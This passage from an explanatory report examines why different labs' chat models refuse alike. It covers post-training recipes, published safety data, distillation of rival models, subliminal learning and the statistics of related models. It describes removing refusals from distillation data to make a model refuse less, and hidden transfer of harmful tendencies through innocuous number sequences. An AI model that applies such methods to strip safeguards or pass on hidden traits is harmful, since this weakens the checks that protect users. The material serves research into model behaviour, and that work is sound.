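| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | fine-tuning on text; reinforcement learning on text and images together |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | fine-tuning; reinforcement learning on reasoning, then agent tasks, then general skills |

Lambert warns in the Interconnects conversation that Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 may be closer to the others than they look, because each developer decides how to present its work. Timbers says the reports on both models discuss a specialist stage. He adds that both developers vary the temperature (how randomly the model picks its next token) during reinforcement learning, but that one recommends starting high and the other starting low, a disagreement that presentation cannot explain.

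The specialist method has practical advantages. Lambert and Timbers explain that training one model on mathematics, code and agent tasks together eventually improves one skill at the expense of another, and that separate teams can work on separate specialists. The method could also affect how models learn to refuse, because Xiaomi trained one of its specialists for safety. Meta instead mixed safety examples with its other training examples in the supervised stage. A model that learns to refuse by copying a safety specialist word by word might represent refusal differently from one that learned it alongside its other skills. Nobody could have made this comparison with the thirteen chat models of 2024.

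This kind of distillation does not by itself make different companies' models more alike. The student and teacher must divide text into the same tokens, which Lambert notes is part of why the method works well within one laboratory's own model family. Training on text written by another company's model does not require this, and Timbers suspects that Chinese laboratories use both methods.

### What developers disclose about refusal

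The comparisons by Lambert and Timbers include little about what developers teach their models to refuse. Meta has published more on this than OpenAI did for InstructGPT. For Llama 2's safety training, annotators wrote prompts that they expected to draw out unsafe answers in a set of risk categories. *Llama 2* lists three broad ones: criminal activities, hateful or harmful activities, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine, finance and law. The annotators then wrote the answers the model should give. Under their guidelines, these answers had to deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks to the user and add further information where possible.

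Almost any developer would want its model to refuse to help with terrorism. Refusing to give unqualified advice is more obviously a choice, since a company could decide that its model should answer medical questions as fully as it can. Joad and colleagues treated refusals to give professional advice as a separate kind, so the refusals that a researcher can study in a model depend partly on decisions like Meta's.

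The wording of refusals can also come directly from annotators. In one published training example, a user asks for a brutal, profane insult, and the sample answer begins "I'm sorry, but I cannot comply with that request." That sentence contains two of the phrases Arditi and colleagues searched for when counting refusals.

After collecting a few thousand such demonstrations, Meta switched to preference training, in which raters chose the safest of several answers. Meta trained its safety reward model on these comparisons and about 44,000 public ones that Anthropic had collected to make its own models harmless, so part of what Llama 2 learned about refusing came from Anthropic's data.

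For Llama 3, Meta kept this approach and added borderline prompts and a guideline on the tone of refusals. Borderline prompts sound alarming but deserve an answer, such as a question about how to steal the spotlight from a friend. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, staff checked all new safety data against the guideline, rewrote old examples to fit it and used a classifier to grade the tone of the results. They also limited how often phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize" appeared in the training data, because early versions apologised too much. Meta describes the guideline's role but doesn't quote it, so readers cannot compare it with any other company's.

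Labs publish little about who their raters are. Ouyang and colleagues hired about forty contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, using a screening test that measured, among other things, their ability to spot harmful outputs. To see whether the results depended on these particular contractors, the team divided them into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the preferences of the unfamiliar group 69.6 per cent of the time, against 72.4 per cent for the groups they had learned from. This is only weak evidence that raters are interchangeable, because all five groups had passed the same test and followed the same instructions. *Llama 2*, by contrast, reports that data from different annotation platforms and vendors could produce models with markedly different performance. Meta does not name the vendors, so outsiders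 cannot tell whether two developers bought their safety data from the same company.

The labs' chat templates differ in form, except that Qwen and Yi share one. Meta introduced a new format for Llama 3, in which header tokens identify the source and destination of each message and termination tokens mark when a speaker has finished. It did so partly because the model needed to send messages to software tools as well as to the user.

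But the training methods treat the templates alike. Meta trained both Llama 2 and Llama 3 only on their predictions of the answer, so the first prediction trained is the one at the last template token, where Arditi and colleagues found most of their refusal directions. This is a second reason why a chat model would settle on "I cannot" or "Sure" at that token. The first is that it has to begin its answer immediately. Neither reason depends on the developer's safety policy.

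The documentation covers only some of the thirteen models in that study. Meta's papers cover only its own five models, and the Llama 3 paper describes the July 2024 models, which were released later than the two Llama 3 models in the study. Lambert's 2024 comparison mentions Google's Gemma 2 only in passing, and neither of his reviews compares safety policies. The Qwen and Yi models are listed as aligned by fine-tuning alone, so the thirteen models were less uniform in their training stages than Lambert's comparison might suggest. How similar their safety data was is unknown.

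### How the methods spread

Published papers are the best-documented route by which methods spread between labs, because researchers cite what they borrow. Ouyang and colleagues took their definition of a good assistant ("helpful, honest, and harmless") from a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues at Anthropic. Meta credits OpenAI for the reward-model formula and Anthropic for context distillation, which Meta used on Llama 2's refusals. In context distillation, the developer puts a safety instruction in front of a prompt, records the model's more careful answer, and trains the model to answer that way without the instruction. Shared datasets can be traced in a similar way. For example, Meta used Anthropic's comparisons to train Llama 2's safety reward model.

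How the specialist recipes spread between labs is harder to trace. Lambert and Timbers credit Xiaomi with introducing multi-teacher distillation and describe DeepSeek and Nvidia as scaling it up. But Timbers noticed that DeepSeek had revised its V3 paper in early 2025, well before Xiaomi's model appeared, to suggest training specialists and combining them. DeepSeek may have needed only the distillation step from Xiaomi, or may have developed most of the method on its own.

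People also carry methods between companies, though the evidence for this is indirect. By the time the InstructGPT paper came out, two of its twenty authors had left OpenAI, Amanda Askell for Anthropic and Paul Christiano for the Alignment Research Center. A footnote in the paper records their moves but doesn't show what they took with them. InstructGPT was trained on human feedback, whereas Anthropic went on to develop Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. Lambert calls it the earliest documented large-scale use of model-generated data for preference training.

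Open code and data could spread a recipe faster than a paper because developers can run them directly, but the clearest case is within one organisation. The Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3 in November 2024 and, according to Lambert on Interconnects, simply applied the recipe to its OLMo 2 models, which it released a month later. Timbers says a team with working reinforcement learning code needs only a few changes to add on-policy distillation. That would make the method easy to copy, but it does not show who copied it from whom.

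Developers who try many methods and keep whichever score best on the same benchmarks will tend to end up with similar methods, even when they do not copy each other. Meta chose DPO over PPO partly because it did better on tests of instruction following such as IFEval, and Apple used benchmark scores to choose its training data. Lambert treated Chatbot Arena scores as a rough measure of post-training quality across the industry. These choices are documented, but no one has measured how much of the overall convergence they explain.

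It is disputed whether the shared stages are necessary or just customary. DeepSeek V3 appeared in December 2024, a month after Tülu 3, with a similar recipe that included reinforcement learning on checkable answers. One team probably could not have copied the other in a month, so it looks more like both solved the same problem in the same way. But Timbers argued on Interconnects that labs make some changes because of fashion rather than careful experiments. His example is preference-based reinforcement learning, which most leading developers had cut back. Nvidia kept a stage of it for Nemotron 3 Super and reported large gains.

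## How does one lab's model enter another lab's training data?

Two developers who use the same methods can still end up with quite different models if their example answers differ. Their models become more closely related when one developer trains on text that the other's model wrote, because they then share a source of data as well as methods. A rival's model can enter a developer's training data by four main routes. The developer can use a published collection of the model's answers, query the model in bulk, pick up its answers from the web by accident, or use it to judge or filter data.

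### Instruction sets written by a rival's model

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Taori and colleagues at Stanford University released Alpaca. They started with 175 examples that people had written and had text-davinci-003, an OpenAI descendant of InstructGPT, write similar instructions and answer them. They collected 52,000 examples this way for less than $500, then used them to fine-tune LLaMA, a Meta base model trained mostly on text from before ChatGPT.

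Within weeks of Alpaca, a team from Berkeley and other universities made Vicuna by fine-tuning a larger LLaMA model on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a sharing site. By their weights, Alpaca and Vicuna both belong to Meta's family, but they learned how an assistant answers from OpenAI's models.

Arditi and colleagues also took their harmless requests from Alpaca, so an OpenAI model wrote the baseline they used to find the refusal direction in all thirteen models. Other everyday requests would probably have worked as well.

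### Deliberate distillation

A developer can also write its own prompts, send them to a rival's model through its API (the interface that lets programs use the model) and train on the answers. The firmest evidence comes from researchers who described doing this. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* covers several of the cases. In November 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with GPT-4o mini, which produced 10,750 bilingual examples for further training of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. These papers show that the practice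 exists, but not that the data went into Alibaba's publicly released Qwen models.

The accusations made in 2026 involve far more data. Anthropic, which develops Claude and does not sell access to it in China, made the first detailed one on 23 February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It alleged that three Chinese developers had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from network addresses and request metadata, in some cases with corroboration from other firms. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

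Most of the alleged traffic concerned coding, reasoning and software tools, but some of DeepSeek's was relevant to how models refuse requests. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as questions about dissidents. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to teach its models to steer conversations away from those topics. If so, DeepSeek chose what its models should avoid and got some of the wording from Claude.

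Anthropic counted exchanges and gave no figure for how many answers were used to train any model. Babu reported in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that the three companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that Anthropic had announced no lawsuits by the next day. Lichtenberg also described a sceptical public reaction, partly because Anthropic had faced accusations over its own training data.

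OpenAI complained before Anthropic did, accusing DeepSeek of distillation in 2025 after DeepSeek released R1, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). In June 2026, Anthropic wrote to two US senators about Alibaba. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June to people linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab.

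Anthropic expanded its claims again in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The September figures below come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), and the MiniMax entry comes from The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*.

| Accused developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Allegation in September |
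|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million exchanges, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, in fourteen days of July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | none | over 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | reselling access to Claude through a shell company |

The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they cannot be added. Infobae also reports Anthropic's claim that Alibaba forced Claude to expose its reasoning and used the results to fine-tune Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It is unclear whether this allegation affects the Qwen3.5 9B model that Son and colleagues tested for refusal, because answers collected from May onward could only have reached versions trained after that.

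Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as those of its own model, Kimi. A researcher who sent test questions to Kimi through Moonshot's service during that period might have been testing Claude. Researchers can avoid this problem by downloading a model's weights and running them locally.

The US government has backed the companies. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory, described in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The agencies name six Chinese firms and say the activity began by late 2024. They say that DeepSeek used American models to help train both V3 and R1, and that Z.ai took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

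China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American accusations over Moonshot's Kimi K3, saying they lacked any actual evidence. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but did not name any (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET).

The companies making the accusations compete with the companies they accuse, and the account logs are private. Anthropic has also long argued for export controls that would hold the accused companies back. Outsiders can't tell how far the government agencies relied on evidence from the accusers. But the published Chinese papers show that researchers do train Qwen models on OpenAI's output, which makes it more plausible that companies do it at scale.

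Sources also disagree about how much distillation contributed to Chinese models' abilities. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason for their progress, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several. The answer may not matter much for refusal. OpenAI began InstructGPT's post-training, and Meta began Llama 2's safety training, with only thousands of written answers. Answers copied from another lab's model could therefore shape how a model refuses, even if there are too few to improve its mathematics much.

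The thirteen models in the 2024 refusal study all came out before the period the advisory covers. These allegations therefore apply mainly to later replications, especially those using newer Qwen or DeepSeek models.

### Chatbot answers on the web

People post chatbot answers on forums, in blogs and in code repositories, and developers collect those pages when they gather text for pretraining. In December 2023, a user of Grok, xAI's chatbot, received a refusal that cited OpenAI's use case policy. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, explained that the web was full of ChatGPT's answers and that xAI had accidentally picked some up when it trained Grok.

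DeepSeek has made a similar admission about its base model. In material published alongside the R1 paper in *Nature* in 2025, it said that it had trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and had not deliberately added OpenAI's output, but that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek also told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. This claim is hard to reconcile with the American advisory, and neither side has published the data that would settle the question.

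Neither company said how much of its data was contaminated, but even a very small share of the web could matter. If a developer collects ten billion pages and one in every 100,000 contains a chatbot's answer, the collection holds 100,000 such answers, more than seven times the roughly 13,000 that OpenAI's contractors wrote for InstructGPT. Because they are scattered through a vast amount of other text, they would affect the model less than the same answers would in fine-tuning. But a base model trained on them would already have learned something about how an assistant declines a request.

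### Outside models as judges and filters

A rival's model can influence training by rating answers, even if it wrote none of them. UltraFeedback, a public dataset from 2023, contains GPT-4's ratings of about 250,000 answers written by a range of models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used preferences derived from it to train Zephyr, a chat model built on a base model from the French developer Mistral. The Allen Institute for AI likewise had GPT-4o rate the answers in Tülu 3's preference data. If GPT-4 slightly prefers apologetic refusals, models trained on its ratings will tend to drift toward them.

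Meta used comparisons from Anthropic for Llama 2's safety reward model, and in those comparisons people had judged answers written by Anthropic's models. Among the thirteen models in the refusal study, this is the clearest case of one developer's model output entering another developer's training data.

Filters can affect pretraining as well. For a web collection called FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face had Meta's Llama 3 70B chat model score about half a million pages for educational value. It then trained a small classifier to imitate the scores and used the classifier to select about 1.3 trillion tokens. People wrote most of the selected pages, but they are pages that the Llama model would have rated highly. The effect on refusal is probably small, but two base models trained on this collection share Llama's influence on the selection as well as the web text.

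Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. DeepSeek could then have rewarded its own model for high grades during reinforcement learning. Searching DeepSeek's training text for Claude's phrases would not reveal this, because DeepSeek's model would have written the text.

### What the student learns from the teacher

Distillation through an API usually works by ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. Suppose the teacher opens 90 per cent of its refusals with "I'm sorry" and the rest with "I can't", and the student gives the first opening a probability of q. The student's average loss on this choice is

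−0.9 × ln(q) − 0.1 × ln(1 − q).

If a teacher model shows a habit in 90% of its responses and the student shows it with probability q, the student's expected cross-entropy loss for that habit is −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q). This loss is about 0.69 when q is 0.5 and falls to its minimum, about 0.33, when q is 0.9. Training therefore pushes the student to show the teacher's habits as often as the teacher does, including habits that nobody chose to copy.

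Models trained on another model's outputs pick up its style especially well. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned several open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models learned to sound confident and well organised, and human raters thought they were about as good as ChatGPT. More targeted tests showed that they had closed little of the gap in ability, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily.

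A model trained on another model's answers picks up its refusals only if the training data contains them. In 2023 the programmer Eric Hartford noticed that open models trained on ChatGPT's answers refused like ChatGPT. He took about 70,000 examples that ChatGPT had written, removed the refusals and moralising answers, and trained a LLaMA model on the remaining 55,000 or so. The new model refused much less often.

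His experience bears on Anthropic's claim that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A developer that asks only for code will collect few refusals, so its model will learn few. Some safeguards are also filters that run outside the model, and training on the model's answers cannot copy them. But a developer that collects answers to a wide range of questions will also get some refusals unless it removes them. Anthropic's claim is therefore plausible for the targeted campaigns it describes but would not hold for every distilled model.

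Reasoning habits can also carry over, which may be why the same opening sentences led two models distilled from R1, one built on Llama and one on Qwen, to refuse. Future distilled models may inherit less reliable habits, because the American agencies advise providers who suspect distillation to limit the depth of reasoning or introduce stylistic inconsistencies (Help Net Security).

Training a student model on a teacher's answers does not copy the teacher's activations. The student learns to produce the teacher's behaviour using the internal structure of its own base model. A shared teacher could therefore explain why a Llama model and a Qwen model refuse the same requests in the same words. It would be a weaker explanation for both models having a refusal direction, since neither was trained on the other's internal vectors.

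### Subliminal learning

Experiments by Cloud and colleagues in 2025 suggest that a teacher model can sometimes pass on traits that do not visibly appear in its text, an effect they called subliminal learning. They had a model with an unusual trait, such as a preference for owls, continue number sequences. They removed any output that did not fit the format and fine-tuned another copy of the same original model on the rest. GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. In another experiment, a model trained to write insecure code passed on a tendency to give harmful advice through number sequences.

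The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, except with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which share a starting point. A toy network with two weights, a and b, shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose its preference for owls equals a, the number it outputs equals a + 3b, and teacher and student both start with a = 1 and b = 1. Training the teacher to prefer owls more raises its a to 2, so it now outputs 5, while the student still outputs 4. The student is then trained to match the teacher's number. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, so with a step size of 0.1 the student's a rises to 1.1 and its b to 1.3. The student now outputs 5, and its preference for owls has also risen slightly, though it was trained only on the number.

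Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. If teacher and student share a starting point, a small enough step toward matching the teacher's outputs never moves the student away from the teacher's own change. A student with a different starting point may use *a* for something unrelated to owls, in which case raising it would not pass on the preference.

Their theorem guarantees the direction of the change but not its size, and later work suggests that the size depends on the details of training. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) also found subliminal learning in Google's Gemma 3 4B, but rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. If that is right, developers who train all the weights have much less to worry about.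 However, the most reliable results came from OpenAI's GPT models, and outsiders can't test the explanation there because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Subliminal learning is probably a minor route between different companies' models, because companies usually start from different weights. Those models more likely pick up traits from the visible content of each other's answers. Subliminal learning matters more when a study includes several models that different groups built on one published base, since hidden traits could pass between them.

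### Models that give the wrong name

Shortly after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users noticed that it often introduced itself as ChatGPT. In one researcher's informal test, it did so in five of eight attempts. Many people took this as proof that DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's output.

When DeepSeek's V3 calls itself ChatGPT, it shows that V3 learned from text in which an assistant does the same. But the web contains a lot of such text, and DeepSeek says that it collected some. A year earlier, users writing in Chinese had found that Google's Gemini introduced itself as Wenxin, Baidu's chatbot, and Chinese web text is a much likelier explanation than secret copying by Google. Li and colleagues (2024) tested 27 models in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* and found this confusion in about a quarter of them. After comparing the models' outputs, they concluded that the cause was hallucination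 (confident invention) rather than copying.

A model that calls itself by another model's name still provides some evidence of distillation. If, to use invented numbers, 60 per cent of models distilled from ChatGPT sometimes call themselves ChatGPT, against 30 per cent of models trained on ChatGPT's output only through web text, then someone who put the probability of distillation at 20 per cent should raise it to about 33 per cent after seeing a model do this. That is a reason to investigate further, but it is far from proof.

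A model giving its own name correctly is even weaker evidence of where its training data came from, because developers can add a few examples stating who made the model, or search the data for rivals' names and delete them. Infobae reports that Anthropic accuses Z.ai of cleaning Claude's reasoning before using it to train its GLM models.

### What developers do not publish

The best-documented cases come from universities, non-profit institutes and companies that publish their data. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish neither their post-training data nor a full list of the outside models that wrote, filtered or judged it. Developers who publish their weights, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, usually withhold the data too. They also have a reason not to disclose any use of rivals' output, since OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models (The Straits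 Times).

Outsiders can't tell what share of any leading model's training data came from another company's model, or whether the model learned its refusals that way. The public evidence also comes mostly from American companies, which can watch for suspicious use of their own services and have published what they found about Chinese developers. Chinese companies that publish their weights can't see who downloads and runs the models privately, so they would have little evidence if American companies distilled their models.

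Anthropic alleges that SenseTime, another Chinese company, trained on Claude transcripts bought from outside data vendors (The Free Press Journal). A developer that buys example answers from a vendor may be unable to tell whether a person or a rival's model wrote them.

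## How much does each further model add to the evidence?

Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in thirteen chat models from four developers. Those developers probably used similar methods, and at least one of them trained on text from another company's model, so the thirteen results provide less evidence than results from thirteen unrelated models would. How much less depends on the question, since the same results can almost completely settle one question and leave another open.

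### A worked example with assumed numbers

Suppose a researcher finds a refusal direction in one chat model and considers three explanations. The direction could be a quirk of that model (probability 0.4), a result of the post-training recipe (0.3), or a result of the training objective (0.3). All probabilities in this example are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

The researcher now examines a second model with the same recipe. If the direction comes from the recipe or the objective, the second model should have one too, but searches sometimes fail, so the chance of finding it is 0.95. If the direction was a quirk of the first model, the chance is only 0.1. Suppose the researcher finds it. By Bayes' theorem, each explanation's new probability is its old probability times the chance of this result, divided by the sum of these products. The products are 0.04 for the quirk and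 0.285 for each of the other two explanations, which add up to 0.61. The probability of a quirk therefore falls from 0.4 to about 0.07, and the probability of each other explanation rises from 0.3 to about 0.47.

| Further models found to have the direction | Quirk of one model | Shared recipe | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| one with the same recipe | 0.066 | 0.467 | 0.467 |
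| two with the same recipe | 0.007 | 0.496 | 0.496 |
| twelve with the same recipe | below 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| twelve with the same recipe and one with a different recipe | below 0.001 | 0.174 | 0.826 |
| only one, with a different recipe | 0.104 | 0.156 | 0.740 |

If two further models show the same result, a quirk of the first model becomes a very unlikely explanation, and ten more change almost nothing. The recipe and the objective remain equally probable explanations however many same-recipe models the researcher adds, because both make agreement equally likely.

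A model trained with a different recipe does distinguish the two explanations. If the direction comes from the objective, the chance of finding it in that model is still 0.95. If it comes from the recipe, the chance is lower, say 0.2, since the model might have such a direction for some other reason. Finding the direction raises the probability of the objective explanation from 0.5 to about 0.83. Without the twelve other models, the same finding would have raised it from 0.3 to 0.74. The test is informative because finding no direction would have lowered the probability from 0.5 to about 0.06.

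It is hard to know whether a recipe really is different. A developer may have its own methods and safety policy but train on web pages full of another chatbot's refusals, as xAI did with Grok. Suppose there is an even chance that the new model inherited the usual recipe through its data. If the direction comes from the recipe, the chance of finding it in the new model is then 0.575, halfway between 0.95 and 0.2, and finding it raises the probability that it comes from the objective only to about 0.62. About three such models provide as much evidence as one that certainly did not inherit the recipe. This assumes that whether each model inherited the recipe is independent of the others, which would not be true if all three developers had collected the same web pages.

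The result also depends on the assumed 0.2. If half of all differently trained models would have a refusal direction for unrelated reasons, finding one in such a model would raise the probability that the objective is the explanation only to 0.66. The example also treats the objective as a single explanation, although next-token prediction and learning from human feedback are different objectives. Telling them apart would require a model trained on one but not the other.

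### Tests that rule out a rival

*Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), by the philosopher of science Jonah Schupbach, explains in general terms why some repetitions count for more than others. On his account, a new test adds support to a hypothesis when it rules out a rival explanation that earlier tests had not. A second test can differ from the first in many ways and still add little if every remaining rival explanation would lead to the same result in both.

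In the worked example, the second model is valuable because it makes the quirk unlikely. Most of the later models add nothing because the only serious alternative explanation left is the recipe they share. Models with a shared recipe can still be evidence against other explanations. The thirteen chat models range from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, so they count strongly against the idea that only small models have a refusal direction. They also use several chat templates, which counts against any explanation based on one template's markers.

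Schupbach's account applies to methods as well as models. One rival explanation is that the direction reflects the topic or tone of the requests that Arditi and colleagues used for every model. Testing a fourteenth model with the same requests would not address this explanation, even if the model had an unusual recipe. Son and colleagues' matched questions do address it, so their study adds more on this point than repeating the original experiment would, even though earlier studies had already covered the model families they used.

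Researchers can only rule out rival explanations that somebody has thought of, and they seldom rule one out completely. In the example, the model with a different recipe reduces the probability of the recipe explanation from 0.5 to 0.17, so that explanation is still quite possible.

### What thirteen related models are worth

Survey researchers face a similar difficulty when they interview several people from one household, because their answers tend to resemble each other. A standard formula converts a number of related cases into an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would carry as much information:

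effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of cases and r is the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always vary together.

The formula comes from the uncertainty of an average. Suppose a researcher measures how strongly the refusal direction affects each of n models and averages the results. If the measurements are independent and each has a variance of 1, the average has a variance of 1/n. If every pair has correlation r, the average has a larger variance, (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective sample size is the number of independent models whose average would have the same variance.

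For thirteen models, a correlation of r = 0.1 gives an effective sample size of about 5.9, and r = 0.5 gives about 1.86. Doubling the number of models to 26 would raise the effective sample size to about 7.4 at r = 0.1 and 1.93 at r = 0.5. Adding more models can never raise it above 1/r, which is ten at a correlation of 0.1 and two at 0.5.

The formula behind these figures applies to the average of a measured quantity and assumes that all the measurements have the same variance. It also uses a single r for every pair of models, although two Llama 2 models surely resemble each other more than either resembles a Gemma model. For an unweighted average, the formula still holds if r is the average correlation over all pairs.

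A more serious problem is that the formula treats the models as a sample from the population that the researcher wants to describe. If all thirteen share a recipe, its effect is the same in each of them, so it shifts their average but does not appear in a correlation calculated from them. The formula could then give a reassuring number for chat models with this recipe and no information about any others. For the yes-or-no finding, nobody can calculate a correlation at all, because all thirteen models had a refusal direction and the results do not vary. A value for r would have to come from some other measure of how alike the models are.

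### Galton's problem

Other sciences met this difficulty long before language models existed. In 1889 Francis Galton objected to comparisons that treat each society as a separate case, because societies inherit customs from common ancestors and copy them from neighbours. Suppose that five peoples keep cattle and pass property from father to son, and five others do neither. The ten cases seem to show a close link between keeping cattle and father-to-son inheritance. But if the first five descend from one ancestral people and the others from another, the two customs may have come together only once, perhaps by accident.

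*Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (Macklin-Cordes and Round, 2022) describes how linguists and biologists responded. Both began by choosing samples of unrelated cases. One linguist sampled fifty languages, with at most one from each major language group and each cultural area. Another, Matthew Dryer, divided the world into five large areas and counted a pattern as significant only if it held in all five, calling it a "trend" if it held in four.

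This approach has two weaknesses. Languages that look unrelated may share a distant ancestor that no one has detected, and a sample strict enough to exclude every possible relationship may be too small for statistical analysis. Both weaknesses apply to chat models. A researcher who accepted only models with no known connection through methods, data or weights might have very few left, and some of those could still have undisclosed connections.

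In 1985 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein found a way to keep all the data. Two sister species resemble each other partly because they share ancestors, but any difference between them must have arisen after they split, so Felsenstein compared the differences instead of the species. He divided each difference by the standard deviation expected for the time since the split. Suppose a trait drifts at random, gaining a variance of 1 per unit of time in each species, and two species split two units ago. The difference between them has an expected variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, so an observed difference of 6 counts as 3. Repeating this up the family tree produces a set of independent comparisons that can be analyzed with ordinary statistics.

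Such corrections matter more in some cases than in others. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, re-examined a claim that languages with more speakers tend to have more distinct sounds. When he treated 1,182 languages as independent, the correlation was 0.39. When he separated the two levels, it was 0.58 between language families but about −0.07 within them, so languages with more speakers did not have more sounds than their close relatives. Languages with few sounds and languages with few speakers are both concentrated in Australia, Oceania and the Americas, which suggests that the history of a few regions produced much of the pattern.

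Another claim held up under the same analysis. Languages that build words with suffixes tend to put words like "in" and "on" after the noun. Across 422 languages, Jäger found a correlation of 0.79 when treating them as independent and 0.71 between families. So a finding can be true even when related cases exaggerate how much evidence there is for it.

Jäger also describes models that use a family tree in place of a single r. In these models, the correlation between two languages falls exponentially with the length of the path between them on the tree. With an illustrative decay rate of 1, the correlation is 0.90 for a path of length 0.1 and 0.14 for a path of length 2. The tree doesn't have to be historically accurate, as long as it predicts which languages resemble each other. Jäger's tree splits the Afro-Asiatic languages into seven separate groups, which is historically wrong but tolerable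 for this purpose.

Family trees represent inheritance better than copying between branches. Macklin-Cordes and Round distinguish two reasons besides inheritance why species or languages can become alike. Material may pass directly between them, as when bacteria exchange genes or one language borrows from another. Or a shared environment may push them in the same direction, as when different animals become smaller on islands. Distillation resembles the first, because it transfers habits from one developer's model to another's. Optimising for the same benchmarks resembles the second, because it can push different developers' models in the same direction.

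### Family trees of climate models

Climate science offers a closer comparison, because it also uses related computer models built by different institutions. A climate model simulates the atmosphere, and often the oceans and ice, to estimate how the climate will respond to changes such as rising carbon dioxide. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) collects simulations from groups around the world. Those groups often borrow each other's code, which can make their simulations agree.

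In 2011 Masson and Knutti grouped climate models by how similar their outputs were. Their work and a successor, *Climate model genealogy* (2013), showed that models sharing code are far more alike than those that don't. The later paper also found that most models in the newest collection were closely tied to their predecessors, and argued that these ties make groups of models harder to interpret but largely go unnoticed.

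Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023), in *Climate Model Code Genealogy and its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*, traced the ancestry of 167 climate models through the published literature and identified twelve main families. Models in the same family often behaved similarly. They proposed weighting models by family or by code, so that a family with many members would not dominate an average. This weighting partly reconciled two generations of CMIP models' differing estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Part of the apparent change therefore seems to have come from a shift in how many models each family contributed.

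Family weighting would be easy to apply to the refusal study, where Alibaba's Qwen family supplied four of the thirteen models. With hypothetical correlations of 0.8 within a family and 0.1 between families, the plain average of the thirteen gives as much evidence as 3.7 independent models, and an average that counts each family equally gives as much as 3.9. If a shared recipe raises the correlation between families to 0.5, both figures fall to about 1.7. Family weighting corrects for an oversized family but not for a cause that all the families share.

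Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, discuss the practice of using one simulation from each modelling centre. They object that it is unclear where to draw the line when centres share a core. Counting one chat model per company has the same problem. They also criticise schemes that give a model less weight because its outputs resemble those of others, since this would penalise good models that agree because they are all accurate.

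Annan and Hargreaves's objection to effective sample sizes is the most relevant here. Pennell and Reichler estimated in 2011 that an older CMIP collection contained the equivalent of eight independent models. Annan and Hargreaves reasoned that if so, each of the eight estimates would be equally likely to fall above or below the truth, and the chance of all eight falling on the same side would be 1 in 128. Scientists could then be 99 per cent sure that the true climate sensitivity lay within the models' range of 2.1 to 4.4 °C. Annan and Hargreaves found this confidence unrealistic because all the models share limitations. An effective sample size of eight accounts for the resemblance between models but not for a bias they all share.

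### Do agreeing climate models justify more confidence?

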